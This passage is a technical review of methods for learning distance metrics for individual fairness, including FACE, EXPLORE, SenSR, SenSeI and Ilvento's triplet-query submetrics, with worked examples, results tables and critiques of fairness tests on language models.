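| Network | No fairness goal (F1 / bias) | Known pairs only (F1 / bias) | PFR (F1 / bias) | FairExpand (F1 / bias) |
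|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | 0.92 / 32,624 | 0.88 / 8,021 | 0.46 / 21 | 0.78 / 2,780 |
| Amazon | 0.93 / 62,277 | 0.85 / 8,982 | 0.39 / 33 | 0.81 / 5,712 |
| Flickr | 0.51 / 10,506 | 0.38 / 906 | 0.44 / 26 | 0.42 / 41 |
| Pubmed | 0.87 / 2,094 | 0.86 / 1,526 | 0.55 / 2 | 0.86 / 1,425 |
| Cora | 0.86 / 360 | 0.85 / 239 | 0.37 / 0 | 0.85 / 261 |
| Citeseer | 0.76 / 111 | 0.75 / 126 | 0.24 / 0 | 0.76 / 77 |

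FairExpand reduced bias on all six networks, with almost no loss of F1 on the last three. PFR, which ignores the connections between nodes, reduced bias further but usually lost much more F1. On Flickr, however, PFR did better on both measures.

Salganik and colleagues combine the two measures in a balance score that gives 70% of the weight to preserving F1 and 30% to reducing bias. They report that FairExpand scored best on five of the six networks, but the averages in the table don't fully support this. On Coauthor, applying the formula to the averages gives 0.90 for known pairs only and 0.87 for FairExpand, while the paper reports 0.81 and 0.84. The order is also reversed on Amazon and Cora. Averaging over several runs could explain small differences, but probably not all of these.

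The bias measure also falls when a model's outputs all get smaller. Halving every output leaves the predicted classes unchanged but cuts bias by three quarters. Adding random pairs lowered bias on Coauthor from 5,141 to 2,780, but this scale effect makes the drop hard to interpret. Salganik and colleagues attribute it to the wider reach of the similarity information, but pulling the outputs of arbitrary nodes together could have the same effect.

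FairExpand's tests counted nodes as "similar" when their features had high cosine similarity, and used no human judgements. The results therefore show how a given standard of similarity might spread through a network, but not whether a few human judgements about fairness would spread correctly.

### Degrees of similarity

A yes-or-no judgement can't show that two people are somewhat alike. With the graded distances in the earlier loan example, the bank's best policy gave Carla a 40% chance of a loan. If arbiters say only that Ana and Ben are similar, the bank can approve both of them, refuse Carla and earn the full $400.

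The cut-off between similar and dissimilar can also have a large effect on scores. Suppose two people have risk scores of 0 and 1, and similar people's scores may differ by at most 0.04. If arbiters call the two similar, each score has to move by at least 0.48 when the change is split equally. If the pair falls just short of the cut-off, neither score has to change.

Someone also has to decide how large a gap between similar people is acceptable. Jung and colleagues let the data owner set this limit, γ, while Shah asked 60 people to judge 200 pairs each. The median acceptable gap in risk scores was 0.039 among Black respondents, who judged African-American defendants, and 0.063 among white respondents, who judged white defendants. The evidence for a real difference between the groups was weak.

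### People whom nobody has compared

Pairwise constraints can also limit the difference between the predictions for two people who were never compared, if a chain of constrained pairs links them. If the predictions for A and B may differ by at most 0.05, and so may those for B and C, then those for A and C may differ by at most 0.10. After 20 such links the limit reaches 1, which allows any two predictions between 0 and 1. The constraints don't limit the difference between people with no chain between them. If the permitted gap is zero, everyone in a chain must get the same prediction, even if the people at either end have little in common.

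The 1,432 constraints in Jung and colleagues' study involved at most 2,864 of the 5,829 defendants, and one student's 33 constraints involved at most 66. The constraints affected everyone else only because the classifiers were linear. A linear rule has few weights, so a change that brings one pair's predictions closer together usually changes other people's predictions too. A flexible enough model could satisfy the student's constraints by changing the predictions for only those 66 people.

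Jung and colleagues prove that, with enough random people and pairs, the average violation in the data is close to the average in the whole population. This guarantee doesn't cover any particular pair, and it requires far more judgements than their study collected. Suppose the family of classifiers has a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility, roughly the number of adjustable weights for linear rules) of 10. With 5,829 people, the part of the bound that depends on judged pairs would require about 3 million judged pairs to keep the two averages within 0.2 of each other.

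PFR does give a rule for new people, since it applies the same V to every record. However, the judgements only identify which people should be close together. The other distances depend on the nearest-neighbour graph, and therefore on an ordinary Euclidean distance that no arbiter has approved.

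## FACE and EXPLORE: learning the distance from comparable examples

*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes two methods for learning an explicit distance from judgements like those in PFR: FACE (factor analysis of comparable embeddings) and EXPLORE (embedded xenial pairs logistic regression). The learned distance applies to any two people, including people nobody has compared.

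FACE and EXPLORE both start from an embedding φ, a list of numbers that encodes a person or a text and that, for text, usually comes from a neural network. They keep φ fixed and learn the matrix Σ of a Mahalanobis distance between embeddings. A good embedding can make up for some weaknesses of the Mahalanobis distance, for instance by including the combined column for group and field that the example of engineers and financiers needed.

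The training data consist of comparable examples, meaning people or texts that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task.

### FACE: removing the directions in which comparable examples differ

FACE assumes that an embedding is a sum of three parts:

φ = Au + Bv + noise.

Here u stands for attributes that should not affect the decision, v for relevant ones, and the matrices A and B determine how each affects the embedding. Nobody observes u or v, but members of a comparable group have roughly the same v, so subtracting the group's average from each member cancels the relevant part and leaves Au plus noise.

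FACE does this for every group and then uses factor analysis to find the few directions that account for most of the remaining variation. These directions span the sensitive subspace. FACE then sets Σ = I − QQᵀ, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, so differences inside it add nothing to the distance and all other differences count in full.

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, the first for gender association (negative for male, positive for female) and the second for pleasantness. John is at (−2, 1), Alex at (0, 1) and Mary at (2, 1). Subtracting the average leaves (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), so the names differ only along the first coordinate. FACE removes it:

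Σ = [0 0; 0 1].

FACE reduces the distance between John and Mary from 4 to 0. It barely changes the distance between "excellent" at (1, 4) and "awful" at (0, −4), from 8.06 to 8, even though it uses no examples of words that should be far apart.

FACE also cannot learn how much the remaining directions should count. Every eigenvalue of Σ is 0 or 1, so FACE either ignores a direction or keeps the weight that the embedding gave it. The data owner must decide how many directions to remove.

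Mukherjee and colleagues proved a two-part bound on the error in Σ. The first part comes from the limited number of examples and shrinks as more are added. The second part remains, however many examples there are, if "comparable" examples also differ in relevant ways.

For example, suppose the female names are also more pleasant in the embedding, with John at (−2, 0), Alex at (0, 1) and Mary at (2, 2). FACE now removes the direction (2, 1). Two words that differ by 1 only in gender association end up 0.45 apart instead of 0, and two that differ by 1 only in pleasantness end up 0.89 apart instead of 1. Adding more names with the same pattern would not change these distances.

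### EXPLORE: fitting the distance to yes-or-no judgements

EXPLORE learns from pairs that people have labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that the probability of a "comparable" answer falls with the squared distance:

P(comparable) = 2 / (1 + exp(d(x, y)²)).

The 2 in the numerator raises the probability at distance zero from one half, as in ordinary logistic regression, to 1, so in the model people always call identical examples comparable. The probability is 0.54 at a squared distance of 1 and 0.04 at 4. EXPLORE chooses the Σ that makes the recorded answers most likely, among matrices that never give a negative squared distance. The log-likelihood is concave in Σ, so a computer can search for the best matrix without getting stuck at a worse local optimum.

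Suppose Σ is diagonal over the same two coordinates, and people call pairs one unit apart in gender association comparable 90% of the time and pairs one unit apart in pleasantness comparable 20% of the time. The best weights are then 0.20 for gender and 2.20 for pleasantness. Unlike FACE, EXPLORE gives directions graded weights, but it needs negative answers as well as positive ones. It also has to fit many more numbers, because a full Σ for a 300-number embedding has 45,150 free entries. Olson and colleagues, whose 2026 algorithm learns from triplet queries, point out that this earlier work on Mahalanobis distances doesn't use such queries.

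Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE when the comparable groups are reliable and EXPLORE when the judgements are noisy. FACE assumes every grouping is correct, so a few wrong ones can badly distort the learned distance. Suppose nine in ten comparable pairs differ by one unit of gender association, and the rest are wrongly paired and differ by four units of pleasantness. The wrong pairs contribute more variation than the correct ones (0.1 × 16 = 1.6 against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9), so FACE, if set to remove one direction, removes pleasantness and keeps gender.

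EXPLORE treats each answer as partly random, but its model assigns zero probability to a "not comparable" answer at distance zero. If gender is irrelevant and the 10% of negative answers above are mistakes, the right weight is 0, yet the fitted weight is 0.20. With that weight, the model predicts that people would call John and Mary, who are four units apart, comparable only 8% of the time. EXPLORE's guarantee that Σ approaches the true matrix as answers accumulate holds only if the response model is correct.

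### Enforcing the distance in training

A distance affects decisions only when someone uses it to train or constrain a model. In *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) introduced SenSR, a method for training models with such a distance, along with an early version of FACE. They modeled SenSR on correspondence studies, in which researchers send out near-identical job applications under different names. In an American study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names.

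SenSR automates the search for such discrepancies. For each training record x_i with label y_i, it looks for a counterpart x that maximizes

loss(x, y_i) − λ d(x_i, x)².

The penalty for moving a record is λ times the squared distance, so changes within the sensitive subspace carry no penalty and other changes carry a large one. After each batch of records, SenSR raises λ if the average squared distance exceeded a set limit and lowers it if the average stayed below. Then it adjusts the model to predict the original labels for the moved records. If replacing the name John with Mary makes the model predict the wrong label, the next round of training corrects for it.

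SenSR trains the model to predict the original label everywhere near x_i, so it mixes fairness with accuracy. Suppose two applicants are at distance zero, and a bank approved one and refused the other. SenSR would train the model to predict both labels for both applicants, which is impossible, and a model that minimizes log loss would assign each a probability of one half.

*SenSeI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) separates the two goals. It minimizes L + ρR, where L is the ordinary prediction loss and R is the largest average difference in outputs that an adversary can produce by moving people a small average distance. R does not penalize any prediction that is the same for both applicants, and the data owner sets the trade-off with ρ. But a model that gives everyone the same output also incurs no penalty from R, just as it satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

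R is an average over people, so a bound on R is weaker than the Lipschitz condition. Yurochkin and Sun proved that if R is at most δ, the share of people who have a close counterpart with an output at least τ away is at most δ/τ. With δ = 0.02 and τ = 0.2, up to 10% of people could still have such a counterpart, and the result doesn't limit which people they are.

### Tests with names and other words

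Mukherjee and colleagues tested FACE and EXPLORE on word embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures, for example, whether names typical of one racial group are closer to pleasant words than names typical of another are. Replacing the usual measure with the learned distances reduced biased associations.

In earlier experiments, Yurochkin and colleagues used such a distance to train a network that labels words as positive or negative from 300-number embeddings. People's names should not affect a text's sentiment, so the researchers treated all names as comparable and measured the gap between the average scores of different groups of names. They also compared the scores of "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food", which contain no names.

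They learned the distance in two ways. The first used a list of about 11,000 baby names from New York City and removed the 50 main directions in which the names differed. The second, the "expert" version, removed the directions of the 94 names used in the test itself.

| Method | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness goal | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
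| Removing the 50 directions from the data | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR with baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR with the 94 test names | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

SenSR nearly eliminated the gaps between names and lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. It did much better than deleting the sensitive directions before training, probably because it also discourages large changes in output from small differences in the directions that remain.

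The expert version did best on the names, as expected, since its distance came from the same 94 names. On the food sentences, its gap was almost five times that of the version trained on baby names. Yurochkin and colleagues call this "fairness over-fitting" and warn that expert knowledge can be too specific to generalize. An evaluation using only the expert's names would have wrongly ranked the expert version above the one trained on baby names.

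Yurochkin and Sun used a FACE-style distance on longer texts. For a toxic comment classifier, they swapped identity words, such as "gay" and "straight", and removed the main directions in which the resulting embeddings differed. Each training run used a random 25 of 50 identity words. They then counted the test comments that received the same decision with all 50 words.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Comments with a stable decision |
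|---|---|---|
| No fairness goal | 0.807 | 62% |
| SenSR | 0.794 | 73% |
| Counterfactual logit pairing | 0.795 | 76% |
| SenSeI | 0.791 | 77% |

Even with SenSeI, changing an identity word could change the decision on nearly a quarter of comments. Counterfactual logit pairing, a simpler method that doesn't use a distance, penalizes differences between the model's outputs for a comment and for the same comment with a word swapped. Its result was within one percentage point of SenSeI's, which is less than the reported uncertainty of four to five points. On a second task, predicting occupations from online biographies, swapping male and female pronouns left 94% of predictions unchanged when the model was trained without a fairness goal and about 98% with any of the three methods, with little change in accuracy.

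### Tests on the Adult data

Adult has no names or words to swap. Yurochkin and colleagues removed three directions: the gender column, the race column and the weighted sum of other attributes that best predicts gender. To test this, they copied every record as a husband and as a wife and counted how often the predicted income class stayed the same (spouse consistency). They did the same with the four combinations of gender and race. The gender gap in the table summarizes how differently the classifier performs for men and women, based on how often it correctly classifies members of each income class.

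| Method | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender and race consistency | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness goal | 82.9% | 0.848 | 0.865 | 0.179 |
| Removing the directions from the data | 82.7% | 0.868 | 1.000 | 0.145 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.082 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 0.934 | 0.984 | 0.068 |
| SenSeI | 76.8% | 0.945 | 0.963 | 0.043 |

Adversarial debiasing, which aims at group fairness, halved the gender gap but worsened both consistency scores. SenSR and SenSeI improved all the fairness measures but lost four and six points of balanced accuracy, respectively. Spouse consistency is the more informative of the two consistency scores because nobody removed the husband and wife columns directly, though a gender predictor is likely to rely on them heavily.

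Mukherjee and colleagues combined SenSR with a distance from EXPLORE on the same dataset. They derived the comparable pairs from the income and gender labels in the records rather than from human judgments, so the experiment tests whether EXPLORE can fit a distance to labels, not whether it can learn what people consider fair. Income labels are also a questionable source, because a woman whose employer underpaid her would count as comparable to less qualified men with the same income.

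The paper's abstract mentions three tasks, but the paper reports only two, word associations and income prediction. Neither task had people say which pairs they considered comparable.

### Whether the guarantee escapes the choice of examples

Mukherjee and colleagues criticize methods that learn fair representations because these methods don't guarantee that a model trained on the representations is individually fair. The criticism applies to LFR, which satisfies a Lipschitz condition only under a distance that it learns itself, and to iFair, where a vendor's cut-off can still separate two almost identical representations. They can offer more of a guarantee because they estimate a fixed target, the true Σ, and use the estimate in a training method that has its own theorem.

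That theorem, from the SenSR paper, bounds how much an auditor who knows the true distance could raise the model's average loss by moving people to comparable counterparts. Part of the bound shrinks as the training set grows, but another part is proportional to the error in the learned distance, and more training records don't reduce it. The error that remains in FACE's distance because its examples differ in relevant ways therefore weakens the guarantee for the final model.

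The theorem also requires that some model in the family performs well on every person and their comparable counterparts. If comparable people have conflicting labels, as with the two loan applicants, no such model exists and the guarantee is uninformative. When the conditions hold, the gap measured on the training data is close to the gap in the population, so the data owner can use it to check a trained model. But the check uses the learned distance, so in the food example there is no reason to expect that a check based on the 94 expert names would have flagged the larger cuisine gap.

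The embedding φ also limits which distances can be learned. If φ assigns two people the same numbers, their distance is zero under every Σ, even if they differ in something that matters for the decision. If φ blends gender with a relevant trait in a single direction, no Σ can remove one and keep the other. The theorems take the embedding as given and assume that the right distance is a Mahalanobis distance on it. Collecting more judgements can't prove that assumption, though poor predictions of new judgements could disprove it.

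So the guarantee holds, but it depends on the examples and the embedding. Anyone worried that a representation may be unfair can examine these two specific things, though someone still has to approve both.

### Embedding distances and language models

Language models make it easy to compute a distance between two texts, and some recent work uses that distance without learning anything about fairness first. In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) paired each of 1,273 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam with its nearest neighbour, measured by the cosine similarity of embeddings from an off-the-shelf model, Qwen3-4B. They gave each pair to a larger model, Qwen3-14B, with a prompt telling it to give similar scores to similar cases and to ignore attributes such as race unless they were clinically relevant. Accuracy rose from 68% to 84%.

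The result concerns only accuracy, since the paper reports no measure of fairness. The Lipschitz condition is an instruction in the prompt, and nothing enforces it. Besides pairing questions, the new protocol used a longer prompt and added a second review of conflicting answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pairing. Pairing each question with a random one would have shown whether similarity mattered. Wang, Shen and colleagues say that the results are "not always stable" and leave learning a metric with clinical supervision to future work.

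Their own examples give reason to doubt the off-the-shelf distance. Two questions with a similarity of 0.90 shared a long study abstract but needed unrelated answers, because one asked about standard errors and the other about the choice of a statistical test. Two questions with a lower similarity, 0.83, described car-crash victims with the same correct diagnosis. The embedding captured shared wording as well as shared medical content. FACE could in principle remove the directions that encode wording, given groups of questions that clinicians consider comparable.

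Other researchers start with prompts that differ only in the social group mentioned, which makes them comparable by construction, and measure the distance between the answers. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts a violation when the semantic similarity of two answers is below 0.9. It compares several similarity measures and favors the one that most consistently finds violations at that threshold. But a measure that finds more violations isn't necessarily more accurate, because it may also penalize harmless rewording. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) also uses a similarity function to compare long answers. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) trains models to behave alike across such prompts, and uses a reward model's quality scores instead of comparing the answers directly. Equal scores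 don't guarantee equal treatment, because two answers can get the same score while recommending different things.

The method most similar to the sensitive subspace edits a language model's internal activations. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding realistic details to a hiring prompt, such as a company's description of its culture, produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Prompts warning against bias did not prevent this. They averaged the model's activations for each group, took the difference between the averages as the direction for race or gender, and set every activation to the midpoint along that direction. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every test and were usually under 1%.

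Karvonen and Marks derived their directions from a synthetic dataset, but these also worked on real CVs, including CVs that hinted at race only through a college affiliation. The directions generalized better than SenSR did with its expert names. However, Karvonen and Marks measured interview rates for groups, which can be equal even when individual outcomes change. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) studied hiring scores based on CV summaries written by language models and found that changing only the name moved some individual scores even when the average gaps between groups vanished. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) aims for fairness to individuals by intervening on internal features tied to sensitive attributes so that predictions depend less on those attributes. It reports improvements on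 tabular data.

Some differences between comparable texts have little to do with group membership, so removing a sensitive subspace would not help with them. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) rewrote consumer complaints in different styles while keeping the facts. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. In one of the three systems tested, the writer's apparent persona accounted for only about 1.6% of the variation between versions. Most of the rest came from the choice of rewriting model, the particular paraphrase, the order of the answer options and random noise.

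## Learning the distance from people's answers

EXPLORE learns from yes-or-no answers about whether two people are comparable. People can often make a finer judgement without naming a number, for instance that one applicant resembles a second more than a third. Researchers call the question "Is person i more similar to j or to k?" a triplet query. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) shows how to build a similarity metric mostly from triplet queries, without assuming that it is a Mahalanobis distance.

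Ilvento's arbiter is a fair-minded person who knows the field, has no explicit biases and answers honestly. The arbiter only has to recognize who is similar to whom, not describe the metric. The arbiter answers triplet queries and some numerical ones, such as how far apart two applicants are on a scale from 0 to 1. Ilvento treats the numerical queries as demanding, because few people are used to giving such numbers and keeping them consistent may get harder as they accumulate.

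Her main results assume that the arbiter never changes their mind or contradicts themselves, and that if there are several arbiters, they agree on every answer.

### Distances that err on the low side

The Lipschitz condition only limits how differently a decision-maker may treat two people. If a learned distance is smaller than the true one for every pair, any decision rule that satisfies the condition under the learned distance also satisfies it under the true one. Ilvento therefore looks for a submetric, a function D′ that never overstates the true distance D by more than a small error α:

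D′(x, y) ≤ D(x, y) + α.

This makes the task easier than the one Dwork and colleagues left open, which was to stay within a fixed factor of the experts' distances in both directions. However, a function that puts everyone at distance zero is also a submetric, and it would force a lender to treat all applicants alike. Ilvento therefore also measures the share of pairs that keep at least a given fraction of their true distance.

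Her construction starts with one person r, the representative, and compares everyone else by their distance from r:

D_r(x, y) = |D(r, x) − D(r, y)|.

By the triangle inequality, D(r, x) is at most D(r, y) + D(x, y), and the same holds with x and y swapped. So D(r, x) and D(r, y) differ by at most D(x, y).

In the earlier loan example, Ana and Ben are 0.10 apart, Ben and Carla 0.55, and Ana and Carla 0.60. With Ben as the representative, the distance between Ana and Carla shrinks to 0.45. If the bank approves Ana for certain, it must now give Carla a 55% chance of a loan instead of 40%, and its best expected profit falls from $315 to $290. With Carla as the representative, only the distance between Ana and Ben shrinks, from 0.10 to 0.05, and the bank can still earn $315. Both submetrics protect all three applicants, but the choice of representative affects the bank's expected profit.

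The protection depends on the triangle inequality, which Dwork and colleagues did not require. Suppose an arbiter places x 0.1 from r and y 0.6 from r, but considers x and y only 0.1 apart. The learned distance between x and y is then 0.5, five times the true distance, and a lender could treat them very differently without violating the fairness condition under the learned distance.

### How many questions the arbiter answers

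Asking for the distance between r and each of 1,000 applicants would take 1,000 numerical queries. Ilvento replaces most of them with triplet queries, which ask "is r more similar to x or to y?" Each answer shows which of the two is closer to r, so a standard sorting algorithm can order all the applicants by their distance from r. Merge sort needs at most 8,977 answers for 1,000 applicants.

The arbiter then gives numerical distances for the first and last people in the list. If these differ by more than α, the algorithm cuts the list in half and repeats the step on each half. Once the first and last distances in a section differ by at most α, everyone in that section gets the first person's distance. With α = 0.1, this takes at most 140 numerical answers, and often far fewer.

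In general, the method needs on the order of N log N triplet queries for N people. Ilvento says the number of numerical queries is on the order of 1/α or log N, whichever is larger. The steps above can require more, closer to 1/α times log N, because the distances may jump by more than α at many places in the list, and the algorithm has to find each jump by repeated halving. For a fixed α, the number of numerical queries still grows only with the logarithm of N.

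Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, warn that N log N queries can be infeasible. At ten seconds per answer, sorting 1,000 applicants around one representative would take about 25 hours.

One representative is rarely enough, because two applicants who are both 0.4 from r get a learned distance of zero, although they could be as much as 0.8 apart. Ilvento therefore uses several representatives and takes the largest of the resulting distances for each pair, which is still a submetric. The similarity metric derived earlier for LFR has almost the same form, with prototypes in place of representatives, but Ilvento gets the distances from the arbiter, whereas LFR adjusts them to minimize a loss.

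Ilvento proves that enough randomly chosen representatives will preserve many distances if people are packed closely enough together. In her example, people are points in a square, and 31% of them have at least 4% of the population within a distance of 0.1. Her formula requires 156 representatives for a 95% chance of success. Sorting 1,000 people by their distance from each representative would take up to 1.4 million triplet queries, nearly three times the number of pairs. Even then, the guarantee that pairs keep a quarter of their distance covers nobody unless more than 48% of all pairs are at least 0.8 apart.

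Ilvento calls these guarantees conservative and says she aimed to show that the approach can work at all. Fewer representatives should be needed if each new one is chosen far from the existing ones. She also thinks that real metrics may be simpler than the records suggest. An admissions officer can't compare two complete applications line by line in their head, and probably judges students by a few underlying qualities, such as talent and work ethic. In that case, distances to a few well-chosen representatives could be enough to place everyone, much as distances from a few landmarks locate a point on a map.

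### People the arbiter has never seen

So far, the method covers only people whom the arbiter has compared with a representative. To extend it to new applicants, Ilvento uses the arbiter's answers to train several classifiers for each representative. Each classifier predicts whether a person is within a certain distance of the representative, such as 0.2 or 0.4. If the classifiers place an applicant beyond 0.2 but within 0.4, the method rounds the distance down to 0.2. It then compares new applicants as before, without asking the arbiter any more questions.

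With enough training data, only a small share of random pairs have a learned distance that exceeds the true one by more than the gap between thresholds. This guarantee, like the averages used by the methods in the previous sections, doesn't protect any particular pair.

The result also assumes that a classifier can learn these thresholds from the records, which fails if the arbiter relies on something the records don't contain. Ilvento's example is a student who took a year away from school, which means something different if the student was ill than if the school had suspended them. She writes that replacing human judgement in sensitive settings "should be viewed as a privilege and not a right", and suggests that people may have to keep making the decisions if arbiters agree with one another but no classifier can reproduce their judgements.

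Ilvento also considers a less precise arbiter, who may call a comparison too close to decide and whose numerical answers may be off by a limited amount. Using this arbiter reduces the number of numerical queries but greatly increases the error. For new people, the learned distance can exceed the true one by up to four times the gap between thresholds, and that gap must be more than twice the arbiter's largest error. If the arbiter's numbers can be wrong by 0.05, the learned distance could be too high by just over 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting that amount from every learned distance would restore the protection, but it would also reduce every learned distance below 0.4 to zero.

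### When the submetric contradicts the arbiter

A submetric can reverse the judgements it was learned from. Suppose an arbiter places applicant a at a distance of 0.2 from b and 0.6 from c, so a is much more similar to b. If a and c are both 0.5 from the representative and b is 0.3 from it, the learned distance is still 0.2 between a and b but zero between a and c, so a counts as more similar to c than to b.

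Ilvento points out that this doesn't break individual fairness as Dwork and colleagues defined it, since no distance has grown. But people may also care about relative treatment. Most people would find a tax system unfair if it charged the richest and the poorest the same rate and the middle class a different one, even if the differences in rates stayed within the limits.

Adding a requirement that dissimilar people be treated differently is not straightforward. With two outcomes, a decision rule gives each person one number, the chance of the better outcome. Three people can all be equally dissimilar from one another, but three different numbers can't all be equally far apart. Ilvento leaves open whether and when a stronger definition is possible.

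### Jurors' ratings of defendants

Ilvento's paper contains no experiment with human arbiters. Wang and colleagues ran one soon afterwards, but asked for ratings rather than comparisons. They acknowledged that people find relative judgements easier, but noted that organizations are more likely to have records of absolute ones. If a metric could be learned from existing ratings, nobody would need to collect new answers.

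They used an online platform to recruit 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or finished in less than 45 minutes, which left 20 people. Each saw the demographic details and criminal history of the same 200 defendants from the COMPAS data. For each defendant, participants rated the likelihood of another crime within two years on a five-point scale, said whether they would grant bail, and said how confident they were in that decision. The survey took 71 minutes on average.

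Wang and colleagues tried three existing algorithms, all of which learn a Mahalanobis distance:

- LMNN pulls defendants with the same rating together and pushes nearby defendants with other ratings away.
- MMC treats defendants with equal ratings as similar pairs and all others as dissimilar pairs.
- LSML learns from triplets, such as the statement that a defendant rated 2 is closer to one rated 3 than to one rated 5.

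LMNN and MMC lose information because they treat the difference between ratings of 1 and 2 like the difference between 1 and 5. LSML keeps the order of the ratings, but its triplets came from those ratings, and no participant answered a triplet query.

The researchers trained each algorithm on 140 defendants, tested it on the other 60 and averaged the results over ten random splits. They compared the learned distances with the Euclidean distance and with the original Mahalanobis distance, which is based on the correlations between attributes. When they predicted a defendant's rating from the ratings of the five nearest neighbours, the learned distances were only slightly better. They also counted how often each distance put a triplet in the wrong order, and here the learned distances were clearly better.

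The paper shows these results for the human ratings only in charts, but it gives numbers for a related experiment in which LSML learned from the COMPAS tool's own risk scores. The Euclidean distance put 40% of the test triplets in the wrong order and the learned distance 38% or 39%, compared with 50% for guessing. On triplets with a wide difference in scores, the error rates were 35% and about 30%, respectively. Wang and colleagues describe this as a large margin, but the results varied by three to six percentage points between splits.

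#### What the ratings measure

These tests measure how well a distance reproduces judgements of risk, not judgements of fairness, because nobody asked the participants who deserved similar treatment. A distance built from risk ratings also treats two defendants with the same rating as alike, even if they received it for very different reasons.

The payment scheme encouraged participants to think about accuracy. On top of a fixed fee, they gained $0.10 for each bail decision that matched whether the defendant had reoffended and lost $0.10 for each one that did not. Their decisions were right 62.4% of the time. A distance learned from people trying to predict recorded outcomes may inherit the biases in those outcomes.

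The bail decisions show how much a risk rating leaves out:

| Participant's risk rating | Average share granted bail | Lowest participant | Highest participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely to reoffend | 99.6% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Unlikely | 96.6% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Neither | 84.7% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Likely | 43.1% | 0% | 95.6% |
| Extremely likely | 18.9% | 0% | 76.5% |

A participant who thought a defendant extremely likely to reoffend could expect to lose money by granting bail. One participant still granted bail to 76.5% of the defendants they rated this way, which could be as few as 13 of 17 people. That participant may have believed that a high risk doesn't always justify detention, or may have misunderstood the task. In either case, a distance learned from the risk ratings can't represent how participants differ in granting bail.

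### A model of mistaken answers

Olson and colleagues return to triplet queries but, unlike Ilvento, don't require the arbiter to give numerical distances or to answer every question correctly. Instead, they assume that the true metric is a Mahalanobis distance and that mistakes follow a particular formula.

The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn the results of paired comparisons into scores. For the question of whether i is more similar to j or to k, it gives

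P(arbiter answers j) = 1 / (1 + exp(d(i, j)² − d(i, k)²)).

If the squared distance is 1 to j and 3 to k, the arbiter correctly answers j with probability 0.88. If the squared distances are 1 and 1.5, the probability falls to 0.62, and if they are equal, the arbiter is guessing. Mistakes are therefore most common when the two distances are similar, which is when a mistake matters least.

Under the same formula, the learned distances are larger when the arbiter answers more carefully. Suppose a second arbiter judges similarity the same way but concentrates harder, and so answers the first question correctly with probability 0.98. Fitting the model to this arbiter's answers doubles all the squared distances, which makes every distance about 1.4 times as large. Under a fixed Lipschitz condition, a decision-maker could then treat people more differently simply because the arbiter was more careful.

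Triplet answers alone therefore can't determine how large a gap in treatment is acceptable. Olson and colleagues define fairness as D(A(x), A(y)) ≤ l · d(x, y), where A is the decision rule and l is a constant that someone has to choose. Ilvento's method uses numerical queries to set the scale of the distance.

#### A good starting point, then gradient descent

Olson and colleagues write the matrix of the Mahalanobis distance as K = AAᵀ, where this A has one row per attribute and only a few columns. With 20 attributes and three columns, the algorithm learns 60 numbers instead of 210. This assumes the arbiter's sense of similarity depends on only three weighted sums of the attributes, much like Ilvento's talent and work ethic.

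The natural way to learn A is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts A's entries to make the recorded answers more likely. Unlike learning the full matrix in EXPLORE, learning A isn't a convex problem, so a bad starting point could leave the algorithm stuck or make it very slow. Olson and colleagues prove that the problem is well behaved near the true matrix, and they use a separate first stage to get close to it.

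The first stage takes each person i in turn and treats everyone else as competitors. Each answer about i is a match won by the person judged farther from i. Rank Centrality, an existing method, sets up a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners, and calculates the share of time the walk would spend on each competitor in the long run. The logarithms of these shares give the squared distances from i, apart from an unknown constant. After doing this for everyone, the algorithm removes the constants and solves an eigenvector problem to find the A that best reproduces these distances when applied to people's records. This stage leaves out the tenth of people with the most extreme records, because very large distances would make the estimates unreliable.

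The second stage runs gradient descent from that starting point. Olson and colleagues prove that after T steps with n people, the error in the learned matrix is, up to a constant factor,

e^(−T) + 1/n.

The first part shrinks quickly as the algorithm runs. The second shrinks only with more people and many more answers, because the theorem assumes the arbiter answers a fixed share of all possible triplets. Halving the second part takes twice as many people and about eight times as many answers.

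The experiments used 120 people and included each possible triplet with probability one half, which makes about 840,000 answers. At ten seconds each, that would be more than a year of full-time work for one arbiter. Under Ilvento's assumption of perfect answers, about 85,000 would be enough to rank everyone by distance from each of the 120 people. The theorem doesn't show that 840,000 answers are necessary, so a version with carefully chosen questions might need far fewer.

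#### Tests with simulated arbiters

Olson and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial records and on real ones about employment, credit card default, diabetes, moving house and crime in communities. For each dataset, they generated a random matrix as the true metric and used the Bradley-Terry formula to simulate answers. The learned matrix quickly approached the true one. They then trained neural networks with SenSeI, using the learned metric, and checked whether the networks were also fair under the true one.

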